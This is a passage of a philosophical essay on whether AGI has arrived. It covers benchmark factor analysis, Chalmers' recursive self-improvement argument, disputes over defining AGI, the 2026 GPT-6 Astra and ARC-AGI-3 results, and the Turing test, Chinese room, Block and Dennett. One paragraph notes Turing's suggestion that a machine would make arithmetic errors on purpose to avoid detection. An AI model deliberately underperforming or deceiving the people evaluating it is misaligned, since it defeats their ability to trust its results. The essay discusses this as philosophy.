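These findings are compatible with a strong general factor, because factor analysis compares models with one another, while a claim about human-level ability compares them with people. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics, and 2, 3 and 4 on a memory test that people find easy. The correlation between the two tests is above 0.99, because the models come in the same order and at similar intervals on both, even though all three do very badly on the memory test.

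The method also cannot detect weaknesses that all the models share. If every model scores zero on a test, there are no differences to correlate, and the test drops out of the analysis. The same happens when every model gets nearly full marks. A set of benchmarks can therefore produce a strong general factor because it omits whatever no model can do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues from its own figure of 75 percent that if most benchmarks measure much the same thing, researchers also need separate tests of basic mental tasks.

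Chilson and Schwitzgebel's expectation that AI will be "strange" thus seems a better guide to these models than the g factor. An employer can often infer from one impressive skill that a job applicant has ordinary ones too, because the skills usually go together in people. With a machine, somebody has to check each skill separately, because an average score can be high even when the machine scores zero on one of them.

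### Predictions without intelligence

Definitions of AGI that list abilities do not require those abilities to have a single cause, so they would still apply if g turned out not to exist. Predictions that treat intelligence as a quantity that will grow would be more open to doubt. In the best known of these, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design a machine more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, and so on.

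The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, accepts that this argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that one can compare it between systems. He then reconstructs it without the assumption. He needs only two specific capacities, which he calls G and H. G might be skill at programming, and H any capacity that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. There are three conditions:

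1. People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
2. An increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
3. H rises with G, at least in the loose sense that a large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H.

Suppose people have a G of 100 and the best system they can build has a G of 110, so the first condition holds. That system has 1.1 times as much G as its makers. By the second condition, the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times as much G as the best they could build, which is at least 121. The next can reach about 133. At this rate, G is more than a hundred times the human level after 49 generations, and by the third condition H eventually reaches any given level.

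All this assumes that nothing stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers calls anything that would stop them, such as a disaster, unwillingness or active prevention, a defeater. He thinks the process is most likely to stop because of unwillingness or prevention.

The first condition fails if people cannot build a better programmer than themselves. Chalmers thinks they can, partly because of his arguments from brain emulation and evolution. The second fails if the gains keep shrinking. If they fall from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, G never gets past 122. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he finds it plausible that small gains in ability lead to large gains in design. The second condition also depends on the scale, because on a logarithmic scale the steps from 100 to 110 to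 121 are equal additions instead of equal multiples, and the same progress no longer meets the condition. An argument about "programming skill" instead of "intelligence" therefore still needs a meaningful way to measure that skill.

The third condition raises the question about g again, because it requires different capacities to rise together. Chalmers calls this a substantive open question, and he weakens the requirement in two ways. First, the capacities need to rise together only within some type of system that people can build. Second, G need not correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer may be better at designing happy systems without being any happier than other people.

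The benchmark studies give the third condition some support, since models that program well usually do well on other tests too. But this pattern comes from models whose developers were increasing their size and training data, which improves many abilities. A system that improved its successors only as programmers might not improve their other abilities. The correlations also cover only the range of ability that existing models have reached, whereas Chalmers needs the connection to hold far beyond it.

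## Whether AGI is a vague, contested or empty term

Even if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, "AGI" could still mean a machine that has enough of them at a high enough level. Nobody has settled how many abilities are enough or how high the level must be, so critics call the term vague, contested or empty. These are different complaints, and only the last implies that the term has no meaning.

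### Vagueness

A vague concept can be coherent. "Tall" and "bald" have no exact boundaries, but both have plenty of clear cases. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, yet after enough removals only one grain remains, and one grain is not a heap. Philosophers have argued over this puzzle since antiquity, but people still use the word "heap" without difficulty.

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving to the Bay Area. The destination is clear from far away, and people start to argue about whether they have arrived only when they get close. A driver leaving Chicago knows to head west. In Vacaville, about 55 miles from San Francisco, two passengers who know exactly where the car is may disagree about whether they have arrived. One may say they have, because the town is in one of the nine counties that make up the Bay Area on official maps,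 while the other may say they haven't, because there is no bay in sight.

A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), treats such arguments as evidence that AGI has not arrived, since a machine that had really crossed the threshold would have ended them. Irving's comparison suggests otherwise. People driving to the Bay Area don't argue about whether they have arrived while they are still in Nebraska. Disagreement is a sign that the boundary is near, but it doesn't show whether the boundary has been crossed.

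The comparison has a limit. People who disagree about where "tall" begins still agree about who is taller, but definitions of AGI often measure different things. Huxiu lists four: economic value (OpenAI), efficient learning (Chollet), a profile of mental abilities (Google DeepMind) and the ability to speed up research (Anthropic).

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why these differences once seemed unimportant. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, a machine would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But progress has been uneven, so a model can meet one definition and fall well short of another. The differences were easy to miss at first, just as two drivers who leave Boston for "the West Coast" may share a road for days before learning that one is going to Seattle and the other to San Diego. Toner concludes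 that the term is now almost useless.

### Essentially contested concepts

People who disagree about AGI often keep arguing even though they know that they define it differently. By contrast, two people arguing about a "bank" stop when they discover that one means a river bank and the other a bank that lends money.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested" concepts that produce this kind of argument. Democracy is a standard example. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. One may care most about whether voters can remove the government, and the other about whether ordinary citizens take part in decisions. Neither will give up the word, because calling a country democratic is partly praise. Gallie thought such disputes could be reasonable on both sides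 and never end.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that AGI partly fits Gallie's description. Calling a machine intelligent is partly praise, intelligence has many components, new cases can change how people apply the word, and each side knows that others use it differently. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all sides recognise the same original example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that people are generally intelligent. The paper predicts from this partial fit that better evidence about what machines can do will not end the dispute by itself.

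*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests one claim against several kinds of definition to show how verdicts can diverge. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it passed only under definitions based on task performance. It did not pass under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or efficient learning. The verdict under economic definitions was undecided, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers.

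One of those negative verdicts depended on evidence that has since changed. It cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test how efficiently a system learns. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 generation of these puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in its *Results*. Evidence may therefore do more to settle the dispute than Gallie's theory suggests. If one machine met every serious definition, few people would care which was correct, just as nobody disputes that downtown San Francisco is in the Bay Area.

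### Whose interests the term serves

Some critics are less concerned with what the term means than with what people use it for. Hanna and Bender point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. A dull but popular product could pass that test, and a brilliant machine that its makers gave away would fail it. They argue that the promise of AGI attracts public money and helps executives avoid accountability. One of their examples is a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. (The Senate later removed it.)

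Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal. They decline to define the term because they think its meaning is contested, and they describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which researchers who use the same word wrongly assume they want the same thing. They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of goals and methods, and including a wider range of people in setting them. If the field needs one shared goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

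Much of this advice is sensible whatever AGI means, but a concept can be clear and still make a poor goal. For example, "the richest person in the world" is a fairly exact description, but becoming that person is a bad aim in life. The suggested replacement is also no more precise than AGI, because people with different politics disagree about what benefits human beings.

Misuse doesn't show that a term lacks meaning either. If a company prints "biodegradable" on a bag that will last for centuries, critics can call the label false because the word means something. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reasonably argues that a company's definition isn't false just because the company profits from a particular verdict, but that it makes a poor public standard, like a safety rule written by the firm it is supposed to restrain.

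The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence "meaningless", though he makes an exception for the g factor. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, takes the more moderate view that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. That seems closer to the truth, because we could not use a meaningless term to distinguish a person from a pocket calculator.

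A particular statement about AGI can still be almost empty. In March 2026 Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. R&D World reports that his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he announced that AGI had arrived, presumably meaning something more by the term than he had in March.

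### The argument in Nature

The most careful case that AGI already exists appeared in February 2026, seven months before Huang's announcement. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego answered yes. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

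1. People have general intelligence, although no individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task.
2. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. The best language models provide more of this evidence than people demand of one another.
5. If individual people have general intelligence, these models therefore have it too.

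Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the university, explains that general intelligence requires breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in each. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers and held that the best models had reached the lower two. The lowest tier is ordinary literacy and conversation. Here they could point to a 2025 experiment in which judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves.

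They also answered a series of objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Language models invent facts | People have false memories and biases |
| They have no body | People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent |
| They set no goals of their own | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent |
| They have no model of the world | It is enough to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
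| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |

In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to do the human tasks that need a body. They can answer that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task. But then somebody has to decide which tasks are cognitive, and whether a machine counts as generally intelligent may depend on that decision.

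The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, rejects the third step. He gives the example of shoppers, who can usually recognise fruit at a glance. If they knew that manufacturers had spent years making things that only look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin argues that a language model's origin is relevant in the same way, and that being cautious because of it is good reasoning rather than bias. He also cites the giant lookup table as proof that good answers don't require intelligence.

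In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) raises the related objection that engineers built language models to predict text, and this is enough to explain their behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Vannacci adds that human behaviour has no such alternative explanation. But the explanation of the models covers less than Vannacci claims. Bergen in effect replies to the objection when he tells Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. It would also be odd if a complete explanation of the brain in terms of neurons showed that people had never been intelligent.

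Maudlin's objection does not depend on the lookup table. As GPT-5's uneven scores showed, one impressive skill is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Chen and colleagues partly address this problem by citing results from many fields, but evidence of what models do well can still fail to show what they cannot do.

Nature also published a reply by the computational social scientists Quattrociocchi and Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that later writers replaced this with benchmark scores or economic value. But Gubrud's 1997 paper had already defined AGI largely by industrial and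 military jobs.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' doubts about benchmarks are more convincing. A model trained on questions like those in a test may do badly when the real task differs slightly. They also describe a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident ratings, a difference that would matter to anyone who relied on those ratings.

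Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that behaviour cannot establish intelligence because different processes can produce the same answers. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, but that definition counts only results. It therefore supports requiring robust behaviour, but not requiring a particular kind of process.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu. In an interview that AGI Society quotes,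 he said more plainly, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Huang's post followed on 6 September. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* records, and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, according to Fortune (2026). Huang does have one, since Nvidia sells the chips. That is a good reason to want independent tests, several of which existed.

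The most discussed test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When ARC Prize (2026) launched it in March, people could solve all the games and the best AI system scored 0.26 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent with the standard harness and at least 96.7 percent with the other.

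Both ways of testing are reasonable. The standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under them. But people who play the games don't forget their reasoning after each move, so the second harness is closer to the human situation in that respect. The scores are misleading only if results from different harnesses are compared. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness, according to The Decoder, so the fair comparison is with 62.7 percent, not 99.9 percent.

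ARC Prize also compared Astra's moves with those of about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure it learned the games more efficiently than people, but the run cost about $17,000, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus bonuses. Whether Astra is "as efficient as a human" depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or in money.

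Other models soon caught up. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 percent. These scores seem to come from the more generous kind of harness, since the same list puts the original GPT-6 at nearly 100 percent.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. The games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of life. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

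AGI Society therefore compared Astra with a longer list of tests that researchers have proposed. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Much of the list had no direct result. The only evidence for Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and Astra could attempt the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house, only by controlling a robot.

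AGI Society points out that a laboratory can have one system that proves theorems and another that runs errands without having a system that can do both. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra found the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

### Eight tasks out of ten

AGI Society also included a criterion from a bet. In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both agreed that this would be strong evidence of generality. They ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring to each task.

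| Standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; follow a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

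A machine that did everything in the first two rows would score only six, so to reach eight it would also need at least two of the four tasks in the last row. An ordinary adult would score about four. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something more like superintelligence than AGI. That would be a fair objection if failure were supposed to show that a machine is not an AGI, but Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence for generality, and fewer than eight need not be strong evidence against it.

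On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew (the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the remark). There is now some evidence against this for at least two of them. ARC-AGI-3 required Astra to learn unfamiliar games, though they are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Judges will have to decide, and the bet gives them broad discretion.

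### Evidence or definition?

One way to classify these disagreements is to ask whether they would remain if both sides accepted every test result. If so, the dispute is about the definition.

Agüera y Arcas would probably hold the same view of Astra if it had done somewhat worse, because he sees later models as improvements on a general intelligence that has already arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that mastering language opens the way to a much broader range of abilities.

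Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet or use so much computing power. Agüera y Arcas could accept that today's models need that much data and computing power. He and Bach disagree about whether "general intelligence" means being able to learn with less.

Goertzel's doubts are partly about evidence. He told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard is human ability, the first remark is hardly a criticism, since a machine that did everything Goertzel can do would be impressive. The second could be tested against evidence if he specified what a creative machine would produce, as Marcus and Brundage did with books, screenplays and discoveries.

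| Dispute | Mainly about | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether general intelligence must work like a human mind | Definition | A decision about what the word is for |
| Whether 62.7 or 99.9 percent is Astra's real score | Definition | A decision about whether the harness is part of the system |
| Whether Astra's skill at learning games carries over to other work | Evidence | Tests on unfamiliar, open-ended tasks |
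| Whether Astra can do eight of Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Mostly evidence | Trials before agreed judges |
| Whether eight tasks are too many to require | Definition | A decision about which people the machine must match |

Some questions about AGI depend on both evidence and definitions. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete jobs of up to about 12 hours unaided with a 50 percent success rate, but only 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate. Better measurements could correct those figures, but most definitions of AGI that refer to human work don't specify a required success rate. An employer might accept 50 percent for a first draft, which is easy to throw away, but not for the payroll. Huxiu also describes a San Francisco shop managed entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

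## Whether performing a task requires understanding or consciousness

Better tests could settle how much work GPT-6 Astra can do, but not whether it understands the work or experiences anything while doing it. If doing the full range of human work requires understanding and experience, anyone who built a machine that did it would also have made a mind, intentionally or not.

### Turing's test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed avoiding this problem by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought the question was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if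 a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. GPT-4.5 did far better than Turing's prediction required in the 2025 experiment that Chen and colleagues cited.

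Turing's imitation game tests how closely a machine resembles a person, which is different from how useful it is. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The machine waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. The mistake may be deliberate, since Turing says later that a machine would have to make mistakes on purpose to avoid giving itself away. Someone using the machine for accounting would want the right answer immediately. Turing also accepts that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so he treats success as evidence of thinking but does not treat failure as evidence against it.

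Turing's test leaves out what happens inside the machine. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. He wrote that we normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares somebody to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, which would also scan. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like this.

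That is a good reply to anyone who demands more proof from machines than from people, but it doesn't establish what the answers are evidence of. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve that mystery to find out how well a machine could play the game.

### The Chinese room

Turing explained how a computer works by comparing it to a clerk who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. Searle imagines himself in the clerk's place, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. Unknown to him, one batch is a story and another contains questions about it. The story might be about a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. If the question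 is whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle hands out the Chinese for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, turned this into an argument with three premises:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols, or syntax.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about something, and this is what Searle means by semantics.
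3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough by itself for having a mind.

The room is supposed to establish the third premise. Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often assume, because he denies only that the right program would be enough for thought regardless of what it ran on. He thinks that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether people could build a thinking machine out of other materials.

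According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the system in the room, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he argues that the system can't understand it either.

This does not quite follow, because part of a person can do something that the person cannot. Somebody's immune system can recognise a virus that they have never heard of, and perhaps the memorised program similarly understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd. He says the only reason to believe it is that the program gives good answers, and that treating good answers as proof of understanding assumes what his critics have to prove. He adds that if good answers were enough, his stomach might understand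 things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. But the stomach is a poor comparison, because it cannot answer questions.

The "robot reply" is that the room lacks contact with the world. A computer inside a robot with a camera and arms could connect the symbol for "hamburger" with actual hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and still learns no Chinese. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient, because they have added a connection with the outside world.

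In the 1990 article, Searle supports his third premise with a variation on the Chinese room. He imagines treating the symbols as chess moves while someone watching through the window takes them for stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols' shapes makes one interpretation correct. This is convincing for a sealed room but less so for the robot, because the chess interpretation wouldn't explain why a certain symbol arrives whenever the camera points at a hamburger. Searle can answer that the man inside still knows nothing about the hamburger. But then the robot reply, like the systems reply, depends on whether a system can understand something its operator doesn't, which the thought experiment doesn't settle.

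Today's language models are neural networks, which seem less like a clerk with a rule book. Searle had already considered such networks in 1990, when he imagined a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of part of a network. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of the men has, just as a brain has features that no neuron has. Searle accepted this possibility but argued that computation could not be the reason, since one man working step by step could carry out the same computation.

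The Churchlands also compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Searle replied that electromagnetic waves have physical effects for scientists to discover, whereas symbols in themselves have none. This is true of a program on paper, but a running computer does have physical effects. Searle thinks his opponents cannot appeal to those effects, because they hold that only the program matters.

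Searle grants that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument is sound, a machine can therefore be useful without being a mind, at least for work that consists of answering questions. The Chinese room assumes that computers can do such work, so it gives no reason to doubt that they can, though people sometimes cite it as one. Searle does not prove this assumption, which was bold in 1980, but language models have made it much easier to accept.

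### A machine that looks up its answers

Turing's test depends on human judges, who can be gullible. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, gives the example of a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program was only about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

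Block therefore considered a stricter standard, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He described a machine that meets this standard for an hour. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that starts with those three lines, and so on.

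Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because it only repeats other people's answers. If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to whichever programmer thought of it. He compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and he accepts that Martians with very different minds could be intelligent.

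*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine does behave differently from a person in that it can't discuss news from after it was programmed or continue a conversation beyond an hour. Block had already replied that a castaway doesn't know recent news either, and that people can't keep talking forever because they eventually die.

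Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long to store. Suppose that a conversation is 100 words long and that there are 1,000 choices for each word. There are then 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible conversations. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if only one conversation in 10^100 made sense, the list would have 10^200 entries, and storing each on a single atom would take the atoms of 10^120 universes. Each extra word multiplies the total by 1,000. Block mentions 10^1500 for an hour's conversation.

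He argues that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. This seems right. If somebody defines a forgery as a painting that experts can tell from the original, the idea of a perfect forgery refutes the definition, even if nobody has painted one.

The example is a much less useful guide to real machines. No real machine can store an answer to everything, so one that does well on genuinely new questions must work out the answers from something far more compact than a list. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an impossibly large search. Block says this definition concedes his point because it refers to what happens inside the machine. He is right, but most people who judge machines by their behaviour could accept this and go on judging them the same way.

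A compact program may still not understand anything. Block also imagines a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in your body and so gives exactly the answers you would give. It needs no enormous list, because it solves the same equations over and over. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but this is far less obvious than it is for the list, because the simulation reproduces everything your brain does when you think.

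### Competence without comprehension

Searle and Block both argue that a system can perform well and still lack something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett draws a different lesson from the same gap in his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living and had to understand arithmetic. Turing realised that one could break their work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension" and credits Charles Darwin with a similar discovery, that natural selection produces efficient and complex organisms without understanding anything.

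In a talk for Big Think, Dennett says that comprehension is an effect of having many competences. For example, a child may learn to recite the numbers, then match them to objects, then add and share out sweets fairly. On Dennett's view, there is no separate step at which understanding is added to these skills. He says that the usual assumption, that comprehension comes first and makes people competent, is backwards. That assumption is why parents send their children to university.

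Dennett's slogan "competence without comprehension" means that a machine can be good at arithmetic without understanding it. But he thinks that enough competences of the right kinds would amount to understanding, so a machine couldn't have every human competence and still understand nothing. He also opposed building conscious agents. Searle thinks that no amount of competence would be enough by itself. The two can agree that a pocket calculator doesn't understand arithmetic and still disagree about whether a machine that can do whatever people can do would understand anything.

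The philosopher Luciano Floridi is closer to Searle. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that AI has made it possible to act successfully without being intelligent or understanding anything. He counts language models as agents because they can learn to do better, unlike a sea wave, which has effects but cannot learn to change them. He also thinks they process only the form of a text, not its meaning.

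One of his examples was that ChatGPT, in early 2023, could not work out the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Such mistakes are poor evidence about the models of December 2026, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. In a published conversation (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025), Floridi says that Searle's criticism still applies. He compares AI to a dishwasher. A visitor who finds clean dishes cannot tell whether a person or a machine washed them, though the two do it in quite different ways.

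The comparison shows that good answers alone don't prove understanding. But clean dishes don't show that a machine washed them either, so Floridi needs a separate reason to deny that language models understand. In another of his analogies, a person and an AI assemble a million-piece jigsaw puzzle on opposite sides of a transparent screen. The person sees Raphael's *School of Athens*, while the AI sees only blank pieces and fits them together by shape. The analogy illustrates his view but doesn't support it, because it assumes that the AI's pieces are blank. His reason for denying that language models understand is still Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics.

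Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter define it by success, while Floridi means something closer to understanding, so his phrase "agency without intelligence" would make little sense to them. In 2023, one could also have objected that a person wrote every prompt and checked every result, so the successful agent was the person and the program together. That objection is weaker now that models can work alone for hours.

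### What consciousness might do

A being can be conscious without understanding what it perceives, so a machine that could work without understanding might still need to be conscious. It would need to be if consciousness serves a function in people that no machine could do without.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, gives consciousness a function. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel. They compete for access to a small workspace, and whatever gets in becomes conscious because it is available to all the others. A driver on a familiar road may steer without noticing it while she plans dinner. If a child runs in front of the car, the sight of the child enters the workspace. She brakes, forgets about dinner, shouts a warning, and can describe the scene an hour later.

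This suggests an argument that a machine able to do everything people do would be conscious:

1. In people, consciousness makes information available to many mental processes at once.
2. People need this for some tasks, especially unfamiliar ones that call for several abilities together.
3. A machine that did all these tasks would need something that does the same job.
4. Anything that does this job is conscious.
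5. Such a machine would therefore be conscious.

The first premise is a scientific hypothesis with serious rivals. The third is plausible if "the same job" means only sharing information widely, since it is hard to see how a machine could combine its abilities otherwise. But then the fourth is hard to believe, because an office's shared calendar also makes information available to everybody, and nobody thinks the calendar is conscious. A defender can describe the job in more detail, with competition for limited space and so on. That makes the fourth premise more plausible and the third less so, since a machine with plenty of memory might have no need for a narrow workspace. (The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim about creative thinking, which he believes only persons can do.)

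The fourth premise also assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If functionalism is false, a machine could have a perfect workspace without having any experience.

### Seth's case for life

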